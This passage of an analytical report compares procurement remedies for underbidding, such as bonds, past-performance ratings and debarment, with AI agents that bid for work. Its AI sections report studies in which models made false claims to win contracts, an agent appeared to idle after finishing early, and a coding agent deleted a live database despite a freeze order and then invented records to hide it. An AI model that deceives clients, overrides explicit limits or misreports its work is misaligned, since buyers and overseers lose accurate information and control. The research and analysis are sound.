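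The surety therefore does much of the checking that small Italian towns could not afford, and it loses its own money if it checks badly. Decarolis suggests bonds as one way to make lowest-price auctions practical for more buyers. A bank's letter of credit is a poorer substitute because the bank makes the contractor pledge assets to cover the whole guarantee, so it takes no risk and has no reason to investigate the firm. The pledge also leaves the contractor with less money to survive a setback.

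Congress first required bonds on public works in 1894, after many insolvent contractors had failed to finish their jobs. By 2003 the requirement covered federal construction contracts above $100,000, and the bond was usually for the full contract price. Calveras and colleagues argue that this can be too much. In the example, a bond of 60 would protect the buyer even from a firm with no money. A bond for the full price would tie up nearly twice as much of the surety's capital, and bidders would add the expense to their prices. In their model, the best bond size depends on how uncertain the cost is, so a tunnel needs a larger bond than a paving job with the same expected cost.

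The case for bonds rests more on theory than on measured results. Calveras and colleagues prove that bonds reduce reckless bidding in their model, but they do not estimate how many defaults bonds have prevented. They report that more than 80,000 American contractors went bankrupt from 1990 to 1997, leaving unfinished projects with liabilities of over $21 billion. That figure combines public and private projects, so it is weak evidence of how well the bond requirement worked. They also assume that sureties know each firm's finances perfectly. A surety that overlooked a weak firm's financial troubles would charge it too little, and the firm could still underbid.

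Bonds can also disadvantage small firms. The surety's fee depends on what a firm could lose, so a careful builder with little capital pays as much as a reckless one. If the surety requires its fee in advance, the firms with the least money may not get a bond. The theory cannot show how many capable firms this excludes.

A bond should make the buyer less afraid of a contractor's threat to walk away, since the surety would have to pay for much of the damage. But it does not pay out when a contractor stays on the job and demands more money. It also does not stop a buy-in by a company that can afford the loss, because that company does not default.

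### How American buyers rate contractors

A large company that would never default may still care about winning its next contract. Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020) report in *Past Performance and Entry in Procurement* that a 1994 reform has required US federal buyers to record how contractors perform and consider those records when making new awards.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires officials to evaluate a contractor at least once a year and again when the work ends. They rate categories including quality, schedule and cost control on a five-step scale from unsatisfactory to exceptional, explain each rating in writing and enter the results in a government-wide database called CPARS. The contractor can add comments, and officials awarding other contracts can see the evaluation within 14 days after the contractor is notified. HigherGov, which sells contract data, puts the total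 at about 120,000 evaluations a year.

People in the field have long suspected that officials inflate these ratings, though it is unclear by how much. An official who gives a poor rating has to defend it to a contractor they may still be working with, while other buyers get most of the benefit. A poor rating may also reflect badly on the official's own project. But high ratings take extra work. Mike Smith, a former sourcing director at the Department of Homeland Security, told Federal News Network that evaluations take too much time to write, especially when officials have to justify a rating above satisfactory.

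If nearly every bidder has a good record, the records do little to separate them. In 2009 GAO reviewed 62 competitions and found that officials had considered past performance in all of them, but that other factors, such as cost or technical approach, generally decided the award. Most officials said they were reluctant to rely on the records, partly because they doubted the information. In *Challenging Unfair CPARS Evaluations* (2020), the lawyers McGrath and Kanzawa describe past performance as "often" the deciding factor. Both accounts could be right, because a bad rating could still lose a firm the contract when its rivals have good ones.

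Buyers can also get into legal trouble by using the ratings too mechanically. SmallGovCon's *GAO to Agency* describes a case in which the Air Force compared bidders using only a chart of the percentages of each rating they had received. The GAO found this unreasonable because the Air Force had not considered whether the earlier work was relevant and had ignored most of the written reports. A buyer therefore has to read and judge each evaluation, which takes time and gives losing bidders more decisions to dispute.

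In 2025 both houses of Congress considered replacing the Pentagon's ratings with a record of negative events only, ExecutiveGov reported. The final defense act left out the change, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. A negative-only record would save officials from justifying high ratings, but it would not reward contractors for doing better than the minimum. Officials who wanted to avoid a dispute could also leave out a failure.

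### An Italian utility that scored compliance

A buyer can make records more useful by checking specific facts. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) studies Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water around Rome. In October 2007, after several fatal accidents, Acea began inspecting electrical work against 136 safety and quality requirements. Inspectors marked each requirement they could check as a pass or a fail. Acea chose the sites and the members of each three-person team at random to reduce the risk of bribery.

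Acea did not tell its contractors why it had changed the inspections until December 2007, when it announced that it would use the results to award future contracts. Price would count for 75 percent of the score and a firm's record over the previous 12 months for 25 percent. Under this formula, a firm that passed 90 percent of its checks would tie with one that passed 50 percent if its bid was higher by about 13 percent of the maximum price.

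Contractors met about 25 percent of the requirements before the announcement. That share rose to more than 80 percent before the first scored auction in 2010 and later settled at about 90 percent. Contractors improved most on the items that counted most toward their scores, which suggests that they responded to the promised reward and not just to being inspected.

Acea's customers also had fewer and shorter blackouts than customers of other Italian utilities. The company had not changed how it inspected work on its water network, and leakage there did not improve relative to other suppliers. This makes better management across the company a less likely explanation for the results.

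Better work did not lead to lasting price increases. Winning prices first fell by 6 to 7 percent of the maximum price, probably because a firm had to win contracts before it could build up a record. They rose back to about their old level once most firms had good scores, then fell again when the new scoring auctions began. The researchers are most confident in their estimates for the period before these auctions, because the auctions also changed how firms bid. They estimate the benefits at €6.6 million a year from fewer blackouts and €3.5 million to €5.3 million from greater safety.

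Acea's contracts had always included penalties for poor work, but the company never enforced them because Italian courts were too slow. The threat of losing future work did deter poor work, probably in part because Acea was the largest buyer in its market, inspected often and counted only recent work.

Acea dropped the scoring in 2011 after complaints from suppliers and doubts about whether the law allowed buyers to score a firm's record as part of its bid. Compliance stayed high for years afterward. Firms may have kept the equipment and habits they had acquired, or may have feared Acea's new power to suspend work after a bad inspection. The study is strong evidence that scoring firms' records can improve safety and quality, but it does not show that doing so makes bids more realistic, because Acea did not score firms on whether their costs matched their estimates.

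### Whether records shut out newcomers

The main objection to scoring past performance is that a new firm has none. Until recently, European law largely prohibited buyers from comparing bidders' records, partly because regulators feared that buyers would use past performance to favor local firms. American senators raised a similar concern on behalf of small businesses. The GAO examined the issue in 2011 and found only one competition in which bidders lacked relevant past performance. Newcomers may have had little trouble showing a record, or firms without one may not have bid.

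Butler and colleagues tested the objection in a laboratory in Rome with 243 participants. In each game, two established firms competed for a contract in each of the first two rounds, and a third firm could join them in the last. Providing high quality cost any winner 2.00, while providing low quality cost an established firm 1.50 and the newcomer 0.125. In three versions of the game, an established firm that delivered high quality was paid double its bid if it won the next round.

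This reward could easily keep the newcomer out. An established firm with a good record could bid as little as 0.75 and still receive 1.50. To win, the newcomer had to bid about 0.74. Without a bonus, that left it a profit of about 0.62, less than the 1.00 it could earn by staying out. If the newcomer also received double its bid, its profit rose to about 1.36, making entry worthwhile.

Rewarding good records raised the share of first-round winners who delivered high quality from 18 percent to about 80 percent. When newcomers started with the lowest score, they entered less often than in games without scoring, but the drop was small enough that it could have been due to chance. When they started with a middle or top score, they entered 8 to 10 percentage points more often. The buyer's average payment rose by 4.2 percent with a middle score and 12.6 percent with a top score.

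A buyer can therefore reward good records without shutting out newcomers, at least in a simple game. Acea did something similar by giving firms with fewer than seven inspections the average score of the bidders in that auction. But only three new firms bid there after the announcement, while 36 earlier bidders did not return. The departures were gradual and did not clearly follow the announcement, so scoring may not have caused them. The Pentagon is also making some allowance for newcomers. It must issue guidance on accepting records from commercial work and on other ways to judge bidders when a requirement has little precedent, according to *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

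### When a bad record costs little

Giving newcomers an average score lets a firm with a poor record improve its chances by closing down and starting again under another name. Calveras and colleagues note that this is easy in construction, where a new company can subcontract everything. American evaluations generally cover the division or unit that did the work, so after a merger or reorganization officials may have to decide whose record it is. A surety has more reason than officials do to find out who is behind a new company, since it will pay if the firm fails again.

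Records also deter underbidding less when the consequences are far away. Suppose an underbid earns a firm 30 today but loses it 50 in profit ten years later. At a discount rate of 8 percent, that loss is worth about 23 today, so the underbid is still profitable. The managers who made the bid may also have left by then. Acea's contractors, by contrast, could lose points within weeks and bid for another job soon afterward. On a long weapons program, annual ratings can give some warning, but the early ones may come before cost problems appear.

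A past-performance rating also matters only to a firm that expects more work from the buyer, so a firm planning to leave the market can ignore it. In *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2013) report that Gil and Marion (2009) studied how California highway contractors work with subcontractors and found that past dealings affected bids only when the firms had prospects of future business.

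A poor past-performance rating does little harm to a company that no rival can replace. The Air Force, for example, plans to order more tankers from Boeing despite years of delays and heavy losses on the first ones.

Some buyers rely on their own judgment instead of a formal score, for example by choosing which firms to invite. Officials can use this freedom to rehire reliable contractors, but also to favor their friends. In a preliminary study, Coviello and colleagues compared Italian public works just below €300,000 with those just above it, where the law gave officials less freedom. Firms that had worked for the same buyer before were less likely to win again above the threshold. The evidence on whether having less freedom led to longer delays was inconclusive.

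### Debarment

Debarment goes further than a low score because it can exclude a firm from competing. Britain's Procurement Act lets a minister put a supplier on a public debarment list after an investigation. Buyers must exclude firms listed on the most serious grounds. If a firm is listed on other grounds, which include serious breaches of earlier contracts, each buyer can decide whether to exclude it. Some grounds also cover companies and people connected with the supplier, which makes it harder for a firm to avoid exclusion by changing its name.

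A central list makes the punishment much larger. If a firm earns a profit of 10 a year from each of six public bodies, exclusion by one costs it 10 a year and exclusion by all six costs it 60. *Should I Share or Should I Not?*, by Albano, Ferrarese and colleagues, examines whether agencies should share such lists. The larger penalty should deter more firms from doing poor work, but it also gives an accused firm more reason to go to court and officials more reason to avoid a dispute.

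Debarment is poorly suited to punishing buy-ins, which are hard to prove. A contractor that underbids, wins change orders and then finishes the work may never have breached its contract. If it is one of only two suppliers, debarring it would also leave the other without a competitor, and the buyer could pay more for later contracts.

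## How AI agents estimate and bid

A contractor may bid too low because it has misjudged the work or because it wants to win. An AI proposer, a system that competes with others by submitting a plan with its claimed cost and risk, could bid too low for the same reasons. Suppose a hospital asks three AI systems how to move its records to new software. The first claims it needs four days and $3,000, and puts the chance of losing data at 1 percent. The other two give higher figures. A person or a fourth AI system has to choose a plan before any work starts.

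### Open agencies

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed dividing AI work among several systems instead of relying on one that both plans and acts. In this "open agency", several AI models propose different plans, others compare them and help to select one, and separate systems carry it out in small steps within a budget and schedule. Drexler thinks this suits large jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug. People can inspect the plans because they have to be written down, and a mistake by one system should do less damage.

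Separating the roles removes one motive for a low bid, because a planner that won't do the work cannot recover a loss through change orders. But if developers reward a model whenever someone approves its plan, it may still learn to make plans look cheap. Even when the estimates are honest, a selector that takes the cheapest of 20 plans is subject to the winner's curse, because the plan it picks is likely to be one whose cost was underestimated. Drexler also notes that the design specifies roles rather than separate systems, so one large model could fill all of them. A critic built on the same model as the planner might then overlook the same problems.

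### MarketBench

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether six AI models could forecast their own performance well enough to bid for work. The tasks were 93 real bug reports from open-source software projects. Before each task, a model stated its chance of fixing the bug in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and AI companies charge for them.

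| Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
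| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

All six models used more tokens than they forecast, and Gemini used 31 times its forecast. The experiment's setup may explain part of this error. The models forecast from the problem and its tests, but in the actual runs they could test and revise their work repeatedly, so some may have been forecasting a single short answer. Their forecasts of success were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and only the two Claude models did better than always forecasting the average success rate.

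The researchers then turned each pair of forecasts into a bid. The buyer would pay only for a successful fix, and a failure would cost the model $2. If a model succeeds with probability p and spends c on tokens, it breaks even when its expected payment, p × b, equals c + 2 × (1 − p). Its break-even bid is therefore:

b = (c + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

Suppose the tokens cost 10 cents and the true chance of success is 80 percent. The break-even bid is about 63 cents. A model that expects to spend only 1 cent on tokens bids 51 cents, while one that gets the token cost right but claims a 95 percent chance of success bids 21 cents. Overconfidence about success therefore lowers the bid much more than underestimating the token cost does.

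Gemini's overestimate of its chance of success explains its results better than its token forecast does. The penalty alone implies a bid of about 15 cents at the 92.9 percent chance Gemini stated, but 48 cents at its actual success rate. Each auction compared one model's bid with a random price limit between zero and $1, so a 15-cent bid should win about 85 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the share Gemini won. GPT-5.2 also badly underestimated its tokens, but it stated a lower chance of success and won very little.

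The result resembles the winner's curse because the model that most underestimated its expected cost won the most work. Unlike the random errors that cause the winner's curse, Gemini's error was systematic, so Gemini would keep winning across tasks.

Gemini still made the largest profit, 30 cents per task. It had no rival in these auctions, and a winner received the price limit instead of its own bid, so bidding low brought it more jobs without reducing its pay. It also succeeded at most tasks, while more cautious models passed up jobs they could have done. However, the 30 cents is hard to reconcile with the $2 penalty, because at Gemini's success rate, earning about 58 cents per success and losing $2 per failure would leave less than 10 cents per task. Gemini's lead may therefore depend on how the study charged for failures.

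Fradkin and Krishnan also gave each model a summary of its record on the other tasks. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7 to 80.6 percent, close to the actual success rate of 79.0 percent. The typical token forecast rose only from 19 to 25 percent of actual use. Average profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task. The summary corrected the models' overall confidence, but their estimates still did not reliably predict which tasks they would fail.

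In a separate test, all six models competed for 50 tasks. They solved 29 in the first run and 23 in a repeat run. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively and took work from better-suited models. That outcome is closer to what a buyer would fear, but a 50-task test is imprecise, as the six-task gap between two supposedly identical runs shows.

### Forecasts of tokens, time and success

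Other studies confirm that models tend to underestimate their token use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models inspected the code and then forecast their token use for 500 software tasks. All eight underestimated it, and the correlation between forecast and actual use was never above 0.39. Some of this error is unavoidable because costs vary when a model repeats the same task. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much.

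In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4. On tasks they ran repeatedly, they asked the agents for a range that should contain the actual token use 90 percent of the time. The agents' ranges contained it only 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 82.0 percent for a statistical model trained on past runs. The statistical model's best single guess was no better than the strongest alternative method before work began, but it became clearly more accurate as the work progressed.

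A trial run can give a buyer a better estimate. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 on five software tasks. Predictions for a task based only on the other tasks were typically off by 161 percent, and a single 11-cent trial run on that task cut the error to 36 percent. But the trial was a complete attempt at the task, and most attempts in the study succeeded, so a buyer might already have the finished work by the time it had a good estimate.

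AI agents err in the other direction when they forecast how long their work will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models overestimated by four to seven times. More recent models do better but still tend to overestimate. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared forecasts with actual running times on 222 tasks and found that GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated by a factor of about 3 on average, GPT-6 Astra by 1.4 and Claude Fable 5.1 by 1.3. People usually underestimate their own completion times, so AI agents do not simply share human optimism bias.

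A generous schedule can also hide idle time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for a set period. In 14 of the 158 runs they could classify, Astra appeared to finish early and then slept.

Success forecasts may be the most dangerous for a buyer, because they change little with the difficulty of the work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to estimate their chances of success on 100 harder software tasks. The table compares their answers with those from MarketBench. The comparison is rough because the studies asked for forecasts differently, and the study with harder tasks used a coding version of GPT-5.2.

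| Model | MarketBench tasks: stated | MarketBench tasks: actual | Harder tasks: stated | Harder tasks: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 99% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% | 70% | 35% |

Opus looked slightly cautious on the easier tasks and badly overconfident on the harder ones. Ignoring token costs, MarketBench's formula gives a bid of $1.13 for Opus's estimated 64 percent chance of success, but $5.41 for its actual success rate of 27 percent.

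Comparing forecasts from several models may not expose overconfidence. Before work began, all three models agreed in 87 percent of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared forecasts were right. Telling a model to look for bugs in a finished solution reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. That check could help a buyer decide whether to accept the work, but it can't help them choose a bidder because it requires a finished solution.

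### The Bidding Arena

In these forecasting studies, the models did not know their true costs or chances of success. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead gave AI bidders the facts and examined what they told a client. Its Bidding Arena has 50 imaginary contracts, each with a list of requirements and a private profile for each of two bidders. In one contract, a clothing company wants an online shop for no more than $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder needs $3,500 and 21 days, and the other needs $6,500 and 10 days, so neither can honestly promise to meet both limits.

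GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played both the client, which saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, which compared their statements with the private profiles. The standard instructions were to highlight strengths and persuade the client, with no mention of lying. When each bidder made a single proposal, between 84 and 94 percent of each model's proposals contained at least one false claim, and the average was between three and four false claims per proposal. When bidders had explicit permission to misrepresent the facts, the range was only slightly higher, at 90 to 98 percent.

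Each model then reviewed the result of a session and rewrote its own strategy. The table gives the results without permission to deceive.

| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Sessions with a false claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 94% to 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 90% to 96% |
| Grok 4 | 10% to 40% | 86% to 90% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% to 44% | 88% to 94% |
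| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% to 20% | 84% to 92% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% to 32% | 88% to 92% |

All six models won far more often, but false claims were already so common that their rate could not rise much. The models may have learned to lie more convincingly, or just to write better proposals. In a smaller test on ten contracts, an agent using Gemini won every time after the researchers told it to compete honestly, but the auditor still found falsehoods in about 40 percent of its turns.

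The low starting win rates are also puzzling. No model won more than 12 percent of the single-proposal sessions in either bidding position, with or without permission to deceive, although the client was told to choose one of the two bidders. This makes the later improvement harder to interpret. The rates of false claims are more trustworthy because they do not depend on whom the client chose.

Using a model as the judge seems to be a smaller problem. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions, agreed with 96 percent of the client's choices, and largely agreed with the auditor about which statements were deceptive. The artificial contracts are a bigger concern, because the winner never had to do the work and the client could not check a claim or refuse to hire the bidder again. The instructions also told bidders that the client could not see their profiles, which may have encouraged the models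 to treat the exercise as a game. One round of revision cannot show that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", as Ying and colleagues call it.

### Ignorance, misstatement and poor bidding

The forecasting studies mainly show that models are ignorant of their own working time and chances of success. The studies did not reward low estimates, and the errors went in different directions. A model trying to look attractive would have no obvious reason to overstate its working time, as Sol did, or to understate its chance of success, as GPT-5.2 did in MarketBench. Fradkin and Krishnan also calculated the bids themselves, so no model chose a low price to win.

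The Bidding Arena shows models misstating the true costs and schedules given in their instructions, and the models could recognize their own false claims. In the ten-contract test, which allowed deception, models that had revised their strategies without guidance later identified every statement that the auditor had marked as deceptive. However, the models were misreporting a profile written for them rather than costs they had estimated themselves.

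A system can also bid poorly when it knows the relevant facts and is not trying to deceive anyone. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models in an auction where the best strategy was to bid exactly what the item was worth to the bidder. They told the models that value, but the models bid on average $0.50 to $5.30 below it, for items worth up to $49. When the models only had to decide whether to stay in as the price rose, the average error fell to between $0.10 and $1.20.

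Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, gave small models the probability of winning with each possible bid. When their reasoning was tightly limited, the models often bid too high. With more room to reason, five of them gained at least 91 percent of the improvement that an exact calculator would have achieved. The bidders in both studies were buying rather than offering to do work, but errors of this kind look easier to fix than not knowing one's own costs.

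None of these studies shows an AI agent estimating its own cost and then deliberately bidding below that estimate to win. Researchers could test for this more easily in AI agents than in contractors, whose private estimates they seldom see. They could ask a model for an estimate with nothing at stake, ask a separate copy of the model to bid for the same job against rivals, and repeat this over many tasks. If the bids were consistently lower than the estimates, competition would be the likely cause.

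## Which procurement remedies work for AI proposers

Some remedies for low bids may work better on AI proposers than on contractors, because a buyer can run an AI proposer on a hundred test jobs before hiring it and could not do the same with a contractor such as Boeing. Remedies that rely on the threat of bankruptcy work only on the companies behind the models, since a model cannot go bankrupt.

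### What the human remedies rely on

Remedies for low bids rely on some or all of six conditions. Three are that the bidder has something to forfeit, keeps the same identity, and wants future work. The other three are that the buyer can measure the outcome, knows enough to question the bid, and can enforce the terms after the award.

An AI model has no money of its own, so a penalty falls on its operator or developer. Those companies also want future work. A model rewarded in training for getting plans approved may act as if it wants future work too, but that reward favors winning the current job over protecting its chances of winning the next one.

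An operator can rename an agent more easily than a builder can start a new company. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a system for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains (shared public ledgers). On the three blockchains studied, only 3 to 15 percent of registered agents had a valid registration file and a live service, and between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers behaved like fake accounts under common control. Faking or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents.

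*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more business as its reputation improves, which also gives it more to gain by cheating. Suppose an operator could take 400 by cheating once, and a good reputation earns it 20 a month. Cheating is worthwhile if the operator would then earn nothing for ten months under a new identity, since it would lose only 200, but not if rebuilding trust would take three years, since it would lose 720. In the ten-month case, a deposit of more than 200 would prevent cheating, but honest operators would have to tie up the same amount.

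A hospital or ministry can avoid open registries by requiring the operator's legal name and the exact model version. This gives the buyer a lasting identity to hold responsible, though that identity belongs to a company rather than the model.

The other three conditions are more favorable. A computer can log every token and minute, although a subtle error may stay hidden for months. A buyer that keeps these logs can make its own forecasts, and in the TokenCast study a statistical model trained on past runs gave much more reliable cost ranges than the agents did. Code can also enforce some terms. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) points out that code can take a deposit automatically after a failed check, so the penalty does not depend on anyone still wanting to impose it.

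A buyer can usually replace an AI system mid-job faster than Panama could have replaced Sacyr, so the buyer has less to fear from a threat to stop work. But the company that supplies the model can still withdraw the model or raise its price.

### Correcting claims from past records

Suppose three proposers offer plans for the same job, and the buyer multiplies each claimed cost by that proposer's average ratio of actual to claimed cost on past jobs.

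| Proposer | Claimed cost | Past ratio of actual to claimed cost | Corrected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| B | 50 | 1.5 | 75 |
| C | 60 | 1.2 | 72 |

A has the lowest claim, but C wins after the correction. If the corrected figures are right, the buyer saves 128.

A can win the next such job by claiming 5, which the buyer corrects to 50. The plan still costs 200, 40 times the claim, but this worsens A's record only slowly. If the record covers ten earlier jobs, A's average ratio of cost to claim rises from 10 to 12.7. The buyer then corrects another claim of 5 to 64, and A wins again. After that job the average reaches 15, so the buyer corrects a claim of 5 to 75 and A loses to C. By then the buyer has paid 256 more than C's plans would have cost. A can also win again by lowering its claim to 4.

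Counting only the latest job would make the record adjust sooner, but A could still win by claiming a cost of 1. The correction also penalizes a proposer for becoming honest. If A found a plan that cost 60 and said so, a ratio of 10 would raise its claim to 600.

The buyer can avoid both problems by ignoring the claim and checking what A's plans for similar jobs have cost. If they cost about 200, A gains nothing by claiming 5. This is reference class forecasting for a single bidder, and it has the usual drawback that A gets no credit for a real improvement unless somebody examines the new plan.

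Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, tested a correction for claims about success instead of cost. Their system, Agora, divides a problem into parts and lets AI models compete for each one. Every model states how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that it can do the part. Agora corrects this number using the model's results on earlier test questions and then calculates a bid:

bid = p^γ − β × cost

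Here p is the corrected confidence, γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes differences near certainty matter less, and β sets the importance of cost. The highest bid wins. The cost is based on the model's price per token and its speed, so a model can't lower it by giving a low estimate. However, the formula leaves out the number of tokens the model will use, which agents forecast badly.

The table shows the percentage of questions each approach got right.

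| Test | Best single model | Auction on stated confidence | Auction on corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with pictures) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

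Without the correction, the auction did worse than the best single model on four of the five tests, because overconfident models won work they could not do. With it, the auction did better on all five, although the gain on AIME was about one problem out of 30.

This is good evidence that records can correct sincere overconfidence. We can infer little from it about a proposer trying to beat the correction, because the models were asked only how confident they were, with no mention of an auction.

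Fradkin and Krishnan came closer to real bidding in a follow-up to MarketBench. They told each model to start from its past success rate, reduced by any past overconfidence, before it bid. The auction then solved 28 of 50 tasks, compared with 23 without the instruction. But the original auction's results had varied by more than five tasks between runs, so the improvement could be chance. A single model that assigned the work without bids solved 27.

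### New versions and unfamiliar tasks

A track record is a poor guide to a different kind of job. Agora gained almost nothing on SciCode, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to basing the correction on competitive programming instead of scientific code. A correction based on MarketBench's tasks would even have raised Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts on the harder software tasks, where it was already badly overconfident.

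New model versions cause the same difficulty. If a buyer awards one job a month and the developer replaces the model every six months, no version completes more than six jobs. The old version's record may not predict how the new one will perform, but if buyers ignore that record, a developer can escape a bad one by releasing an update.

The buyer can instead run the new version on old jobs whose costs it knows. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends performance tests to insurers, because AI agents change so quickly that records of past losses soon go out of date. The buyer's test would be less useful if the new model had seen the old jobs in training.

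### Judging the plan and rejecting outliers

A buyer can also avoid asking bidders for a cost. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SALE, in which each agent bids with a short written plan. SALE estimates the cost from the plan's length and the agent's price per token, because long plans tend to lead to long and less reliable runs. All the agents, including the plan's author, then score the plan from 0 to 5. SALE combines these scores with a statistical measure of how unpredictable the plan's wording is and chooses the plan with the best balance of value and cost, which the winning agent then carries out.

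The researchers tested SALE with four sizes of the Qwen3 model on tasks that take people from a few seconds to an hour. Compared with always using the largest model, SALE raised the success rate from 63.8 to 67.3 percent on search tasks and from 58.4 to 61.1 percent on coding. The average price per token fell by 42 percent on search and 25 percent on coding. Total cost would fall by as much only if the chosen agents used about as many tokens as the largest model. Running the auction added less than 1 percent to the cost of the work.

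An agent cannot understate its price under SALE, but it could learn to write a shorter plan for the same work. SALE might encourage this, because it shows cheaper agents the plans that won and lost similar auctions and lets them revise their own. Success rates rose slightly with these revisions, so any such shortening does not seem to have done much harm. The agents also earned nothing by winning, unlike a commercial operator's proposer.

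When the largest agent failed, it had often planned to answer from memory instead of using its tools, or to skip basic checks. These choices were visible before the work began, which supports asking a low bidder to explain its method, as European buyers do when a tender is abnormally low.

Comparing prices alone is riskier, because AI proposers may all be wrong in the same way. Suppose four proposers built on the same model bid 19, 20, 20 and 21, a fifth built on another model bids 60, and the job will cost any of them 60. A buyer that compares each bid with the middle one will see nothing unusual about the low bids and may think the accurate one is inflated. A buyer that picks the bid closest to the average of 28 would choose 21.

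Bids from products with different names may often come from the same model, since Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. A developer could also enter many copies under different names to move the average bid, much as the firms in Turin moved it by coordinating their bids. A buyer that uses a rule based on the average bid should require bidders to name their underlying model and count all bids from the same model as one. No study has yet shown how much this would help.

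### Fixed budgets and hidden cuts in quality

When an AI proposer claims that work costing 200 will cost 5, the simplest remedy is a fixed budget. The buyer stops paying at 5, so it loses 5 and some time. Software can enforce this limit exactly, but stopping a hospital's data transfer halfway could leave patient records split between two systems.

But the buyer may not want to stop. Suppose the finished work is worth 90, the budget was 50, and the agent reports that another 20 will complete it. The buyer should pay the 20 if it believes the report, and it will face the same choice if the agent asks for another 20 later. A proposer that expects extensions can treat the budget as a first installment. Automatic enforcement does not solve this, because the buyer can still order the unfinished part as a new job.

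An agent that is running out of money may also leave out something the buyer won't notice. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that developers give AI systems to incomplete contracts, which don't cover every situation because nobody can foresee them all and some outcomes are too hard to describe or verify. The paper draws on an older result in economics that strongly rewarding what the buyer can measure takes effort away from what the buyer can't. For example, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend repairs that a car does not need. Buyers can therefore do better by rewarding the measurable part less.

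If the hospital sets a strict limit on days and dollars, every record could arrive without anyone having checked that the allergies are correct. Random inspection would help, provided the agent cannot predict which records the hospital will check. If one record in a thousand is wrong, a random sample of 3,000 will contain at least one error 95 percent of the time.

Human contractors have reasons besides pay to fill the gaps in a contract. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a person paid only to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, because breaking it could lead to a lawsuit, a bad reputation or embarrassment. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Today's language models know much more about such norms than the robots of 2018 did, but they don't always follow even explicit instructions. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the company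 Replit that deleted a live database despite an order to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover it up.

The argument about incomplete contracts remains mostly theoretical. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) calls its specific implications for language models underexplored.

### Approving the work in stages

Staged approval limits the damage from a wrong estimate, even if the buyer doesn't know the right one. The hospital could first pay for a list of its records, then for a trial on a copy of them, and then for moving one ward's records. If the first tenth of a job that A priced at 5 costs 20 instead of 0.5, the hospital knows that A's estimate was far too low. It still has C's plan and can switch to it without a new competition.

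The buyer should define the stages itself, since a proposer could put the easy work first so that its estimate looks accurate until late in the job. Somebody also has to check each stage, which reduces the benefit of automation.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, tested a more selective approach, requiring human review or a protected test environment only when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the precaution. On records of 1,000 real coding runs, this approach cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent. The losses were estimated from written rules because no settled insurance claims for AI agents were available. The test covered damage done by agents, not the accuracy of their cost estimates.

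### Making promises about time and risk count

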